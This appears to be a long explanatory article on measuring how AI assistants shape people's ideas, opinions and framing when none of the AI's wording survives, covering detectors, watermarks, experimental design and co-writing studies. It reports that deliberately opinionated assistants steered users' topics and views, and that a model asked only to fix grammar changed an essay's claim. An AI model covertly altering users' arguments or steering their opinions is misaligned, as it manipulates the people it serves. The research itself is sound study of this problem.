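# How to measure AI's influence on thinking when no AI-written text remains

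## What authorship detection can and cannot see

People ask language models to write for them. They also use them to brainstorm, try out an argument or read up on a subject before writing anything themselves, which can change what they think and say even if none of the model's words reach the page. Most tools for detecting AI involvement examine a document's words or the file that holds them, so they can miss this influence. Measuring it requires comparing people, groups and large bodies of writing with and without AI.

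A dispute over a newspaper column in August 2026 centred on the difference between words and ideas. On August 24, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening to hold down yields on US government debt. Readers noticed phrases typical of AI prose, and the economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from wording alone whether AI wrote a passage: "100 percent of this text is AI". The next day, the Washington news outlet NOTUS published Druckenmiller's response in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said "of course I used AI", for the same reason that he uses a calculator, but denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

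Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, stood by the column and said what mattered was whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument". *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal found no breach of its policies and added no note for readers. In his own column that week, excerpted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), Gigot compared AI to the speechwriters whom politicians and chief executives employ, and wrote of Druckenmiller that "the ideas were his". He holds the Journal's own opinion writers to a stricter rule, under which they may not use AI to produce their ideas or their prose. He also doubted that disclosure would work, according to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, because editors would have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot.

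Sahm's result and Gigot's defence do not contradict each other, because the first is evidence about the column's prose and the second is about its ideas. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prose provenance, which is who or what wrote a document's words, from idea provenance, which is who or what supplied its claims, events and organisation. As Rajendhran and colleagues point out, Gigot supported his defence with nothing from the writing process, such as chat logs. He relied on Druckenmiller's long experience and known views, which are good evidence that Druckenmiller believes what the column argues. They are weaker evidence about who chose and ordered the arguments, since a person can sincerely believe an argument that a chatbot proposed an hour earlier.

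### Text detectors

Early detectors relied on perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. Models tend to generate words they rate as likely, so developers took low perplexity as a sign of AI. But plenty of human writing is predictable too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Perplexity-based detectors also tend to flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. In an account of its own method, Pangram explains that the Declaration appears thousands of times in language models' training data, which makes every next word predictable to them.

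Newer detectors learn from examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, started with about 28 million documents that people wrote in 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common online. They trained a first classifier on a mixture of human documents and "synthetic mirrors", AI texts made to closely match the content of the human ones. They then ran it on the larger pool, collected the human documents it mistook for AI, had language models write mirrors of those, and retrained it on these harder examples.

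Pangram aims to give each AI double the same topic, tone and length as its human original, so that the classifier can't use these to tell the two apart. It has to rely on whatever still differs, much of which is word choice and phrasing. Some differences in content remain. For instance, when Emi and Spero built their test set, they often had a model invent a title for a human essay and then write a new essay under that title, which left the model free to choose its own examples. But the method pushes the classifier towards style, so, as Pangram (2025) told customers, its detector "cannot infer where an idea came from".

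The figure of 100 percent in the Druckenmiller case is the share of the text that received an AI label when Pangram's software divided the document into windows and labeled each one. It is not a probability, and it does not measure how much of the thinking AI did. A person may still have contributed to the text, because *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) defines "fully AI-generated" broadly enough to include a human draft that AI has heavily rewritten. The result is therefore compatible with Druckenmiller's account of working with the tool and turning down its suggestions, but also with the possibility that he asked for an argument and got one.

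Detectors can still be good at identifying AI-written text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three leading commercial detectors, including Pangram. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written text wrongly flagged as AI, and the false negative rate, which is the share of AI text passed as human. They used about 2,000 human passages, from novels to résumés, and AI versions from four language models. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, their results show that detection is workable. Performance varies with the kind of writing. Emi, Thai and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged 0.03% of some 63,000 pieces of academic writing in English, but 3.5% of nearly 13,000 poems.

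How much to trust a flag also depends on how common AI text is. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote half the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct.

Better software can reduce such errors only up to a point, and Schnell gives the limit in a formula. Suppose that each text comes from a human source or an AI source, that both are equally likely, and that an ideal detector knows how probable every possible text is under each. It always picks the more probable source. Its average error is still

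½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum over all possible texts of the difference between the two probabilities, ignoring its sign. TV is 1 when the two sources never produce the same text and 0 when they produce every text equally often. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible error is 5%. At 0 it is 50%, which is a coin toss.

### Watermarks and origin metadata

A text detector works on any passage, whoever or whatever wrote it. Watermarks and metadata depend on someone having marked the material in advance.

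A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a language model's choice of words. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary randomly into a favoured half and a disfavoured half before each new word, and makes the model more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the splits and count the favoured words. If a person writes 200 words without the model, about 100 of them should be favoured, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations too high, which almost never happens by chance. The test requires the right key and a fairly long run of the model's own words, mostly in their original order.

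Origin metadata is a record that travels with a file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program that follows the standard can attach a statement of which tool created the file and what edits came later. The statement is signed and includes a digital fingerprint of the content, so a later change to either will show. The evidence is the record, not the wording, and the record is usually lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot's window into an email.

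### Words and ideas from different sources

Prose provenance and idea provenance can each be human or AI, which gives four combinations.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| **Human words** | A parent writes to the school about a dangerous crossing, from notes made at the kerb. | A resident asks a chatbot for the best case against a new bus lane, then writes to the local paper unaided. |
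| **AI words** | A tenant lists what is wrong with the boiler and has a chatbot turn the list into a formal letter. | A student types in an essay title and hands in whatever comes back. |

The words and ideas in a text could come from different people long before language models existed. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026), which covers the Druckenmiller case, notes that junior staff and outside firms have often ghostwritten op-eds for well-known people. AI has made letters like the tenant's much easier to produce. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing-related requests to ChatGPT were to modify text that the user had provided. A few weeks before the Druckenmiller case, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, stating that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the newspaper's code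 forbids AI in the writing process. If Hausmann wrote that draft himself, the column expressed his own ideas with some of the wording supplied by AI.

The resident's letter is harder to document because it leaves so little evidence, but some writers have described similar habits. The columnist who writes the newsletter Slow Boring uses Anthropic's model Claude to explore hypotheses and build analogies for possible use in columns. According to The Argument's *Yeah, this is going to suck*, Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* says her uses of AI include generating pushback on a column's thesis. Neither writer describes taking a whole argument from a model, and a chatbot's objection may well leave a thesis unchanged. Most real cases fall between the corners of the table.

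### A letter that passes every check

Suppose the chatbot gives the resident a plan for the letter: open with the loss of parking outside the shops, then cover the cost, answer the point about air quality, and end with the example of a street where a similar scheme failed. The resident reads the plan, closes the chat, and writes a letter that follows it, but composes every sentence alone.

A text detector should label the letter human, because the vocabulary and phrasing are the resident's. A watermark test should find favoured words at about the rate expected by chance, because any watermark was in the wording of the plan, which stayed in the chat. The letter's metadata, if it has any, will name a word processor. All three results are correct because the resident did write the letter, and even a perfect detector would give the same answer. The resident has hidden nothing, unlike someone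 who disguises AI text on purpose, and may be happy to tell anyone who asks.

Rajendhran and colleagues ran a similar test with fiction. Volunteers wrote 50 stories from scratch, each following the outline of an AI-generated story. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of their stories and all of the AI originals. Fifty short stories by computer scientists are a small and unusual sample, but the result is what one would expect given how the detector was trained.

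Pangram's makers would probably not count it as a failure if their detector labeled a text "human" when AI had influenced only the thinking behind it. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, told the Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* that AI can be "a very useful tool for research", and contrasted this with people who do not bother to write their own newsletters. The label becomes a problem when someone takes it as evidence about how the thinking was done.

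Las Vergnas (2026) challenges that inference in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* with a thought experiment about two researchers. One has a language model construct an argument and accepts it without criticism. The other develops the same argument in a long exchange with the model, examining it critically throughout. Both then ask the model to write the argument up, and both receive the same text, word for word. Finer categories of AI involvement cannot separate the two researchers, because their texts are identical. The same problem arises with the human-written bus-lane letter, because a neighbour who had never used a chatbot could, in principle, have written an identical one.

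Identical letters are an extreme case. To apply Schnell's formula to an ordinary one, let the two sources be people writing from their own plans and people writing from AI plans. Both groups have the same habits of vocabulary and grammar, so if a detector uses only style, TV should be close to 0 and the lowest achievable error close to that of a coin toss. The groups may still differ in which claims they make and how they arrange them, and IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues built, depends on that possibility.

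Counts of AI text in published writing have the same blind spot. Semafor ran a month of guest columns from three publications, 310 in all, through Pangram. Its article *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that 10 were at least 80% AI and another 40 were partly AI. Pangram's spokesperson gave a false positive rate of 0.01%, at which one would expect far less than one false alarm among 310 columns, so the ten were probably flagged correctly. For the other 260, the test shows only that the wording looks human. Any number of those columnists might have got their argument from a chatbot.

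### Opinions, framing and idea diversity

Surviving text is AI-generated wording that remains in a person's final document. The plan for the bus-lane letter left no surviving text, but it may have changed what the resident thought and wrote. Influence without surviving text is the change in a person's opinions, framing or ideas that using AI causes and that would remain even if the person kept none of the AI's words.

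Opinions are the most familiar of these outcomes. The resident may have been mildly against the bus lane before the chat and strongly against it afterwards. A researcher can ask the resident to rate their opinion on a scale, even if they never write a letter.

Framing is the selection of topics and considerations through which someone presents an issue, and it can change while their opinion stays the same. For example, a resident who had always opposed a cycle lane might have written a letter about cyclists' safety at a junction, but instead wrote about parking and cost because the chatbot's plan for the letter began there. A reader can see the letter's framing but not the framing the resident would have chosen without the chatbot, so a claim of influence needs some comparison from outside the letter.

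Idea diversity is how much ideas differ across a group of people. Suppose 100 residents write to a newspaper without using AI, and 25 letters open with each of four points, parking, cost, safety and noise. Two letters picked at random have about a 76% chance of opening with different points. If all 100 residents consult similar chatbots first, and 70 then open with parking and 10 with each of the other points, the chance drops to about 48%. Researchers call such a fall in diversity among people who use similar AI systems homogenization.

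Each letter in the second batch could be sincere, accurate and better argued than the one its author would have written alone, but the council still hears less about noise and safety than it otherwise would have. Nobody could find that loss by inspecting a single letter, because diversity is a property of a group of letters. A letter that opens with parking could belong to either batch, and even a complete record of how its author wrote it would not show what the other 99 residents said.

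## Defining the effect and choosing what to compare it with

Suppose the resident who asked a chatbot about the bus lane later rates the scheme on a scale from 1 (strongly in favour) to 5 (strongly against), and answers 4. The chatbot's influence on that opinion is the difference between 4 and the answer the same resident would have given at the same moment without using it. If that answer is 3, the influence is one point. If it is also 4, the chatbot did not change the opinion, however closely the letter follows its plan. Statisticians call the two answers potential outcomes and write the effect on person *i* as

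Yᵢ(AI) − Yᵢ(no AI)

Y can also stand for a feature of the letter's framing, such as whether it opens with parking.

Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the resident either used the chatbot or didn't. With software, researchers can observe both. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) studied an image generator that can write a short plan before it draws. The researchers ran each request with and without the plan, kept the random seed and everything else fixed, and subtracted one image's score from the other's. A person can't be returned to the same starting state, so if the resident wrote one letter alone and then a second with the chatbot, the work on the first would affect the second.

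Random assignment gets around the problem for groups. If a coin toss decides whether each of several hundred residents uses a chatbot, the two groups will have a similar mix of drivers, cyclists and shopkeepers, with only chance differences. The average opinion in the group without AI is then an estimate of what the AI group's average would have been without the chatbot. As Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, the difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

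The average shift is much less informative about any one person. An average shift of 0.40 could mean that 40% of people moved one point against the bus lane and the rest didn't move, or that 70% moved one point against it and 30% moved one point in favour. For the same reason, no experiment on other people can establish how much AI changed Stanley Druckenmiller's argument about the bond market.

### Separating ideas from words

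An experiment that lets one group use a chatbot freely and gives the other group none measures the total effect of AI. To find the part that needs no surviving text, a researcher can vary two things separately: whether the AI supplies ideas, and whether its wording may stay in the document. This makes four groups:

- **No AI:** people plan and write alone.
- **Wording only:** people write a full draft alone, and the AI polishes their sentences without adding claims.
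- **Ideas only:** people discuss the subject with the AI, then lose access to it and write every sentence themselves.
- **Both:** people get ideas from the AI and may keep its wording.

Everyone has to do the same writing task, because writing can change opinions by itself. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), people who wrote in defence of the side they opposed moved 0.91 towards moderation on the study's stance measure, and even people who debated for their own side moved 0.18. If only the AI users wrote a letter, the comparison would attribute the effect of writing to the AI.

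In this invented example, the AI argues against the bus lane, and the figures are each group's average opinion afterwards on the five-point scale.

| | Only the person's wording | AI wording allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's own ideas** | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| **AI ideas** | 3.30 | 3.40 |

The total effect of AI is 3.40 − 3.00 = 0.40. The ideas-only group, which kept none of the AI's words, differs from the no-AI group by 0.30, so three-quarters of the total effect is present even when no AI-written text remains.

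The wording-only effect is 0.05. Adding it to the ideas-only effect of 0.30 gives 0.35, which is 0.05 less than the total effect of 0.40. The difference is an interaction: AI wording has a larger effect on people who also got AI ideas. It moves opinion by 0.05 among people with their own ideas (from 3.00 to 3.05) and by 0.10 among people with AI ideas (from 3.30 to 3.40). Perhaps an unfamiliar argument persuades people more when they can keep a polished statement of it. Because the interaction comes from combining AI ideas with AI wording, a researcher should report it separately and not add it to either share.

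The interaction is also very hard to measure. If opinions have a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the ideas-only effect of 0.30 points at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 12,500 per group for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

### Keeping the groups distinct

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this four-group design in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, a pilot study of Korean undergraduates who wrote argumentative essays. They instructed ChatGPT to give each group only its assigned kind of help, and measured students' confidence in their own writing, not their opinions. Only 13 students remained in the analysis, two of them in the ideas-only group, so the results can't establish the size of any effect. They do show that the design is workable, but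 also that students may not use the help as intended. In the wording-only group, most students pasted in a complete draft for general revision instead of asking about particular sentences.

Revising a text with a language model can change what the text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. A model told to fix only the grammar returned a version saying that America is not ready until it can introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The edit added a condition and made the conclusion more favourable to the technology.

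Readers notice such shifts too. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. Other people rated both versions without knowing where they came from. When the AI had only the writer's numerical rating of a proposal, ratings of the text and its writer shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales from 0 to 100. When it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, the average shift was 6.0 points. These ratings measure readers' impressions, and the writers' own opinions may not have changed. But writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Someone who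 accepts a firmer statement of their view may come to hold it.

So a small effect in the wording-only group could come from ideas the AI added while polishing the text. To check for this, researchers can have raters who don't know which group each draft came from list its claims before and after the edit, and then report how often the AI added, dropped or changed a claim. Restricting the AI to spelling and punctuation would make this less likely, but it would also be less like the way people use AI.

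Withholding AI while people plan is not enough to isolate its effect on style and execution. The experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) withheld it for that purpose, then gave participants a general-purpose assistant for the writing stage, which a writer who gets stuck halfway through can ask for another argument.

In the ideas-only group, the order of work matters. *Timing Matters* (2025) compares people who used a language model from the start with people who first thought alone. The early users' ideas were more similar to the model's, with an average similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for those who thought alone first. An experiment in which everyone brainstorms alone first may therefore find a smaller effect than one in which everyone starts with the chat. Both results would be correct, because they measure different ways of using the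 model.

### Choosing a baseline

"Without AI" can mean several things. If the resident had not opened a chatbot, they might have written from memory, searched the web, read a leaflet or phoned a friend. In the invented example, the average opinion in the ideas-only group was 3.30. The table adds invented averages for four possible comparison groups, whose members all write their letters unaided.

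| Comparison group | Average opinion | Apparent effect of the chatbot | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.00 | 0.30 | What does using the chatbot change, compared with thinking alone? |
| Web search | 3.20 | 0.10 | What changes when people ask a chatbot instead of searching? |
| Static list of the same arguments | 3.25 | 0.05 | What does the exchange add to the arguments themselves? |
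| Human partner | 3.35 | −0.05 | Does a chatbot sway people more than another person would? |

All four effects can be correct at once. The chatbot may have had a large influence even if its effect differs little from that of the static list, since the list may persuade people for the same reason. A small difference would mean that the influence came from the arguments, so a leaflet with the same slant could do much the same. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, however, reports that suggestions appearing as people wrote influenced them more than the same suggestions shown as static text. Paul Gigot's comparison of AI to speechwriters implies a human partner as the baseline. That baseline suits the question of whether AI is worse than the help that public figures already had, but it would hide any influence that chatbots and speechwriters share.

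No help is the natural baseline for testing whether AI use changes thinking at all. Web search may be a fairer baseline for setting policy on chatbots in schools or newsrooms, because few people there would otherwise work without sources. Having no help also affects people differently. In Song and colleagues' no-AI group, one student who habitually used AI had great difficulty writing without it and accounted for much of the group's low average confidence. Song and colleagues suggest recording how much participants normally rely on AI and balancing the groups accordingly.

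Some experiments compare one chatbot with another. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. The gap of 28 percentage points measures the effect of constant disagreement. The comparison doesn't show why 31% of the second group changed their opinion. The reasons could include the balanced chatbot's arguments, further thought, or people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

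A baseline matters just as much when the outcome is similarity between texts. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. They compared texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Average similarity to the suggestion was 0.676 for writing by people who saw it and 0.642 for writing by people who had never seen it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the resemblance came from writing about the same story, though 0.676 might have looked like heavy borrowing without the baseline.

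### Groups that select themselves

Comparing people who accepted the AI's text with those who refused it, after an experiment is over, can show an effect where none exists, because people may accept text that matches what they already think. Suppose 100 residents use a chatbot that changes nobody's opinion of a bus lane. Fifty already dislike the lane, with an average opposition score of 4, and keep the chatbot's sentences. The other fifty like it, with an average of 2, and delete them. The comparison shows a difference of two points, although the true effect is zero.

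In general, the difference in such a comparison is the effect plus selection, the gap that would have existed anyway. Nobody can observe selection directly in people, but it can be measured in the image experiments in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, because every request also ran without a plan. Without one, images scored 0.874 on average across all requests but 0.940 on requests whose subject the model could identify. Comparing planned images from those requests with unplanned images from all requests would therefore overstate the plan's benefit by 0.066.

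People who reject an AI's suggestions can also be influenced by them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with an assistant that offered opinionated suggestions. Most accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with them, which is the selection problem in the bus-lane example. But one participant who disliked the assistant's rosy view deleted its sentences and argued against the points they raised. A comparison that treated this person as free of AI influence could miss an effect.

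The error can occur even in a randomised study. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without a language model and 55 to have one available. They then divided the 55 into light and heavy users, and found that the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. They set the rule for this division before analysing the results, but people still chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay. The model may well have made essays more neutral, but the 68.9% figure mixes that effect with differences between the people in the two groups.

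Comparing all 55 with all 45 would restore the benefit of random assignment and measure the effect of having AI available. If access affects people only when they use the AI, researchers can also estimate the average effect on users. For example, if access moves average opinion by 0.20 and half of those offered the AI use it, the average effect on those users is 0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40. The calculation fails if "use" means accepting text, because suggestions can influence people who reject them.

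Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 had selected participants by, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have affected. Analyzing a subset is safe if the treatment could not have affected who is in it. *E-TRIALS* (2025), which covers experiments on a learning platform, describes an analysis of only those students who pressed a help button. Students could not know which version of the help they would get until they pressed it, so the same students would have pressed it under either assignment. Similarly, an experiment comparing two differently slanted chatbots can leave out people who never open the chat, provided the two look identical beforehand. An experiment with a no-chatbot group can't do this, because researchers can't tell who in that group would have opened the chat.

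Researchers who want to know whether AI sways some people more than others can measure the relevant traits before the experiment begins. But the questions may change how people respond to what follows, a problem Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A resident who has just rated the bus lane may read the chatbot's arguments more defensively.

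### Asking people whether AI influenced them

Asking people whether AI influenced their thinking measures only how much influence they noticed. To report the actual effect, they would have to know what they would have thought without AI, which neither they nor the researcher observed. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed denied being influenced, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Druckenmiller likewise mentioned the many suggestions he had rejected. Both statements may be true, but they describe control over the text.

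People can also overstate how much a chatbot changed their view, so a researcher can't correct self-reports by assuming that people always underestimate. Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people who are asked how information changed their view often report the view itself. According to Barari et al. (2025), supporters therefore say they became more supportive, and opponents say they became more opposed. A resident who has always hated the bus lane might say the chatbot turned them against it.

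Graham and Coppock propose asking people what their attitude is now, and then what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. People who are asked this way get the direction of an effect wrong far less often. The question is closer to the definition of influence, but people can still only guess at the second answer.

Welzel and Vincent collected both self-reports and measurements. In one of their two tasks, the AI suggested a set of bullet points, much like the plan for the bus-lane letter, and 22 people said they had used it. Yet on three of the four measures, including shared vocabulary and overall meaning, writing by people who saw the bullet points was not significantly closer to the bullet points than writing by people who didn't see them. Either the measures missed a real influence on the direction of the writing, or people credited the suggestion with ideas they would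 have had anyway.

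## Tracing suggested topics and framings into self-written text

When an AI assistant is built into a writing program, the software can record every keystroke, every suggestion that appears and whether the writer accepts it. Researchers can then look for suggested topics in the sentences the writer typed, without having to rely on what writers say influenced them.

Suppose the resident writes the bus-lane letter with an assistant that offers a continuation whenever the resident pauses. It suggests a sentence saying that customers will have nowhere to park. The resident accepts it, then types another about an elderly mother who can't walk far from the car. The assistant then suggests that the lane will make cycling safer. The resident rejects this and types that cyclists will be no safer with delivery vans stopped in the lane. If the accepted sentence is removed, the resident wrote every remaining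 word, but the letter still covers parking and cycling safety, both of which the assistant raised first.

### From keystrokes to topics

Bhat and colleagues traced topics this way in short posts about whether social media is good for society. Their logs came from an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which randomly gave people an assistant that praised social media, one that criticised it, or none. After removing incomplete and unusual sessions, they kept 1,291 of the original 1,506: 423 with the positive assistant, 406 with the critical one and 462 without AI.

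They split each assisted session at the writer's pauses into bursts of typing, each followed by the suggestions that appeared after it. To build a list of topics, they had a language model propose up to three topics for each sentence in a 30% sample of the writing and suggestions. Software grouped the several thousand proposals into 40 clusters, which two researchers merged and split by hand into 20 topics. For example, they combined anxiety and depression into "mental health". Another language model then divided each burst wherever the topic changed and labelled the pieces. A sentence about lonely teenagers who also face bullying could count towards two topics, and a general statement that social media is good for society counted towards none.

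The next step is to remove the text that the writer accepted from the AI. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) describes an exact way to do this, using a different set of 1,447 writing sessions. Software replays every insertion and deletion in order and tags each character as the writer's or the AI's. The final tags show which AI characters remain. But if a writer retypes a suggestion, the software tags those characters as the writer's, so researchers should also compare typed sentences with the suggestions that were on screen just before.

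### How writers took up suggestions

Logs record when a topic appeared but not what the writer was thinking, so Bhat and colleagues held their 19 interviews as soon as each person had finished writing with a positive or critical assistant. The interviewer replayed each session, stopped where a suggestion had appeared, and asked what the person had been planning to write. Bhat and colleagues used the answers to develop a three-stage account of "reactive writing".

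The first is attention capture, in which a suggestion interrupts the writer's own search for ideas. Suggestions appeared when people stopped typing for a second or two, often while they were working out their next sentence. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

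The logs fit this description. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average session of roughly 250 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that, given how often and how long people paused when writing without AI, suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. People probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging suggestions. This also helps explain why people who accepted an average of 31% of their text from the AI finished only about 7.5% sooner.

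In the second stage, inclusion by agreement, writers asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, which took less effort than working out what they thought. Some accepted anything that did not contradict their argument. One had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and instead discussed fake news, mental health and harassment. Two participants came to trust the assistant enough to accept sentences before reading them to the end.

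In the third stage, later personalisation, writers adapted the AI's material to their own voice and experience. One accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then added a personal example because they felt the sentence needed explaining. Another described the result of such editing as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

Writers who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes still wrote about its topic. The person who deleted the assistant's rosy sentences argued against them, and another participant said that a suggestion "made me want to push back at it" and wrote about the same topic negatively. A rebuttal and an endorsement get the same topic label. That suits a study of framing, because the suggestion affected what the post was about, but a study of opinion would also need to record which side each sentence took.

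Participants still felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. One noticed having moved away from a neutral position but wasn't troubled, because the change could always be reversed. Participants controlled which suggestions stayed in the text but not which ones they saw.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, a theory from research on news media that the public comes to consider important the issues that news organisations emphasise. The political scientist Bernard Cohen argued that the press may succeed in telling people what to think about even when it fails to tell them what to think. Agenda-setting would explain how the framing of a post can change even though its writer agrees with every sentence in it. A resident who thinks parking matters has no reason to reject a suggested sentence about it, but may then never mention the noise from buses.

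### How much of the writing followed the suggestions

Bhat and colleagues measured the link between suggestions and writing twice, first in whole posts and then in only the text people typed themselves.

| | Whole post | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion on it, compared with none | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

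If the other 2.48 words are accepted text, even a perfect detector of accepted text would miss about 44% of the extra words associated with a suggestion (1.95 of 4.43), because the writer typed them.

For example, suppose 20% of people would write about a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 raises the share who write about it to about 50%. Multiplying the original odds by 1.65 raises the share who type something about it themselves to about 29%.

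The pattern also appears in the averages for each topic. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' posts. Users typed about half of that text themselves, or 7.5% of all text in the posts. Across the 20 topics and two assistants, a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the final text and 51% of the variation in how much people typed about it themselves.

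### Suggestions also follow the writer

These figures don't isolate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depend on what people are already writing. The assistant continues the writer's text, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. A writer who stays on the subject for several sentences will also pause more often and see more such suggestions. Some of the 1.95 words therefore reflect the writer's influence on the assistant.

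When Jakesch and colleagues first tested the assistants, the model's suggestions tended to match the opinion of writers who argued strongly against the intended side. They therefore inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to steer the suggestions back. Raters judged that, even with this instruction, only 62% of the model's endings to sentences the writer had begun supported the intended side, compared with 86% of the full sentences it suggested. These figures concern opinions, but a model that completes someone's sentence must usually follow the sentence's topic as well.

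Accounting for the order of events would partly solve this problem. Bhat and colleagues combined all the suggestions and writing from each session, so a suggestion counted even if it appeared after the writer had finished with the topic. A stricter analysis would count only topics the assistant raised first, and only what the person typed afterwards. It would still include topics the person was about to mention anyway. One interviewee said the assistant's text was "along the lines of what I was thinking".

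Random assignment deals with both problems. Suppose an assistant only repeats the topics its users raise. Of 100 residents, 40 raise parking, see suggestions about it and write about it, while the other 60 do none of these. Seeing a parking suggestion perfectly predicts writing about parking, although the assistant has influenced nobody. Now suppose a researcher randomly gives half of a larger group an assistant meant to promote parking as a topic and the other half one meant to promote safety. If both assistants only repeat what users raise, about 40% of each half will write about parking, and comparing the two halves will correctly show no effect.

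In the real experiment, users of the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing without AI did, and users of the positive assistant devoted more to global connections. Echoing alone can't explain these differences, because the experiment assigned the assistants at random. This is good evidence that the assistants changed what whole posts were about, but those posts include text that users accepted from the assistants.

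The evidence for self-written text is weaker. The analysis of topic averages partly uses the random assignment, since the two assistants promoted different topics. But it also includes topics such as friends and family, which both assistants suggested and many people would have raised unprompted. A cleaner test would compare how many words the two groups typed themselves about each topic. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal" and recommend causal studies as the next step.

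Even that comparison would not quite isolate the influence that remains when no AI-written text survives. The resident wrote the sentence about an elderly mother after accepting one about parking, and might not have written it if the accept key had been disabled. Without a ready-made sentence to accept, the resident might instead have typed more about parking. The 1.95 words could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what would remain if people kept none of the AI's words. An experiment could test this with a version of the ideas-only group that sees suggestions but cannot accept them.

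The assistants were also deliberately one-sided. Bhat and colleagues chose this extreme case to make the process easier to see, and they warn that the effects may be weaker with more neutral models or less intrusive designs. They argue that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer, so some steering is likely even without an intended bias. These numbers don't measure how large that steering would be.

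### Self-descriptions and cultural framing

In a smaller experiment, *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (2023), Poddar, Sinha and colleagues tested topic choice directly. They asked people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-sharing site. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to favour hobbies, work or hospitality. They analysed data from 192 people.

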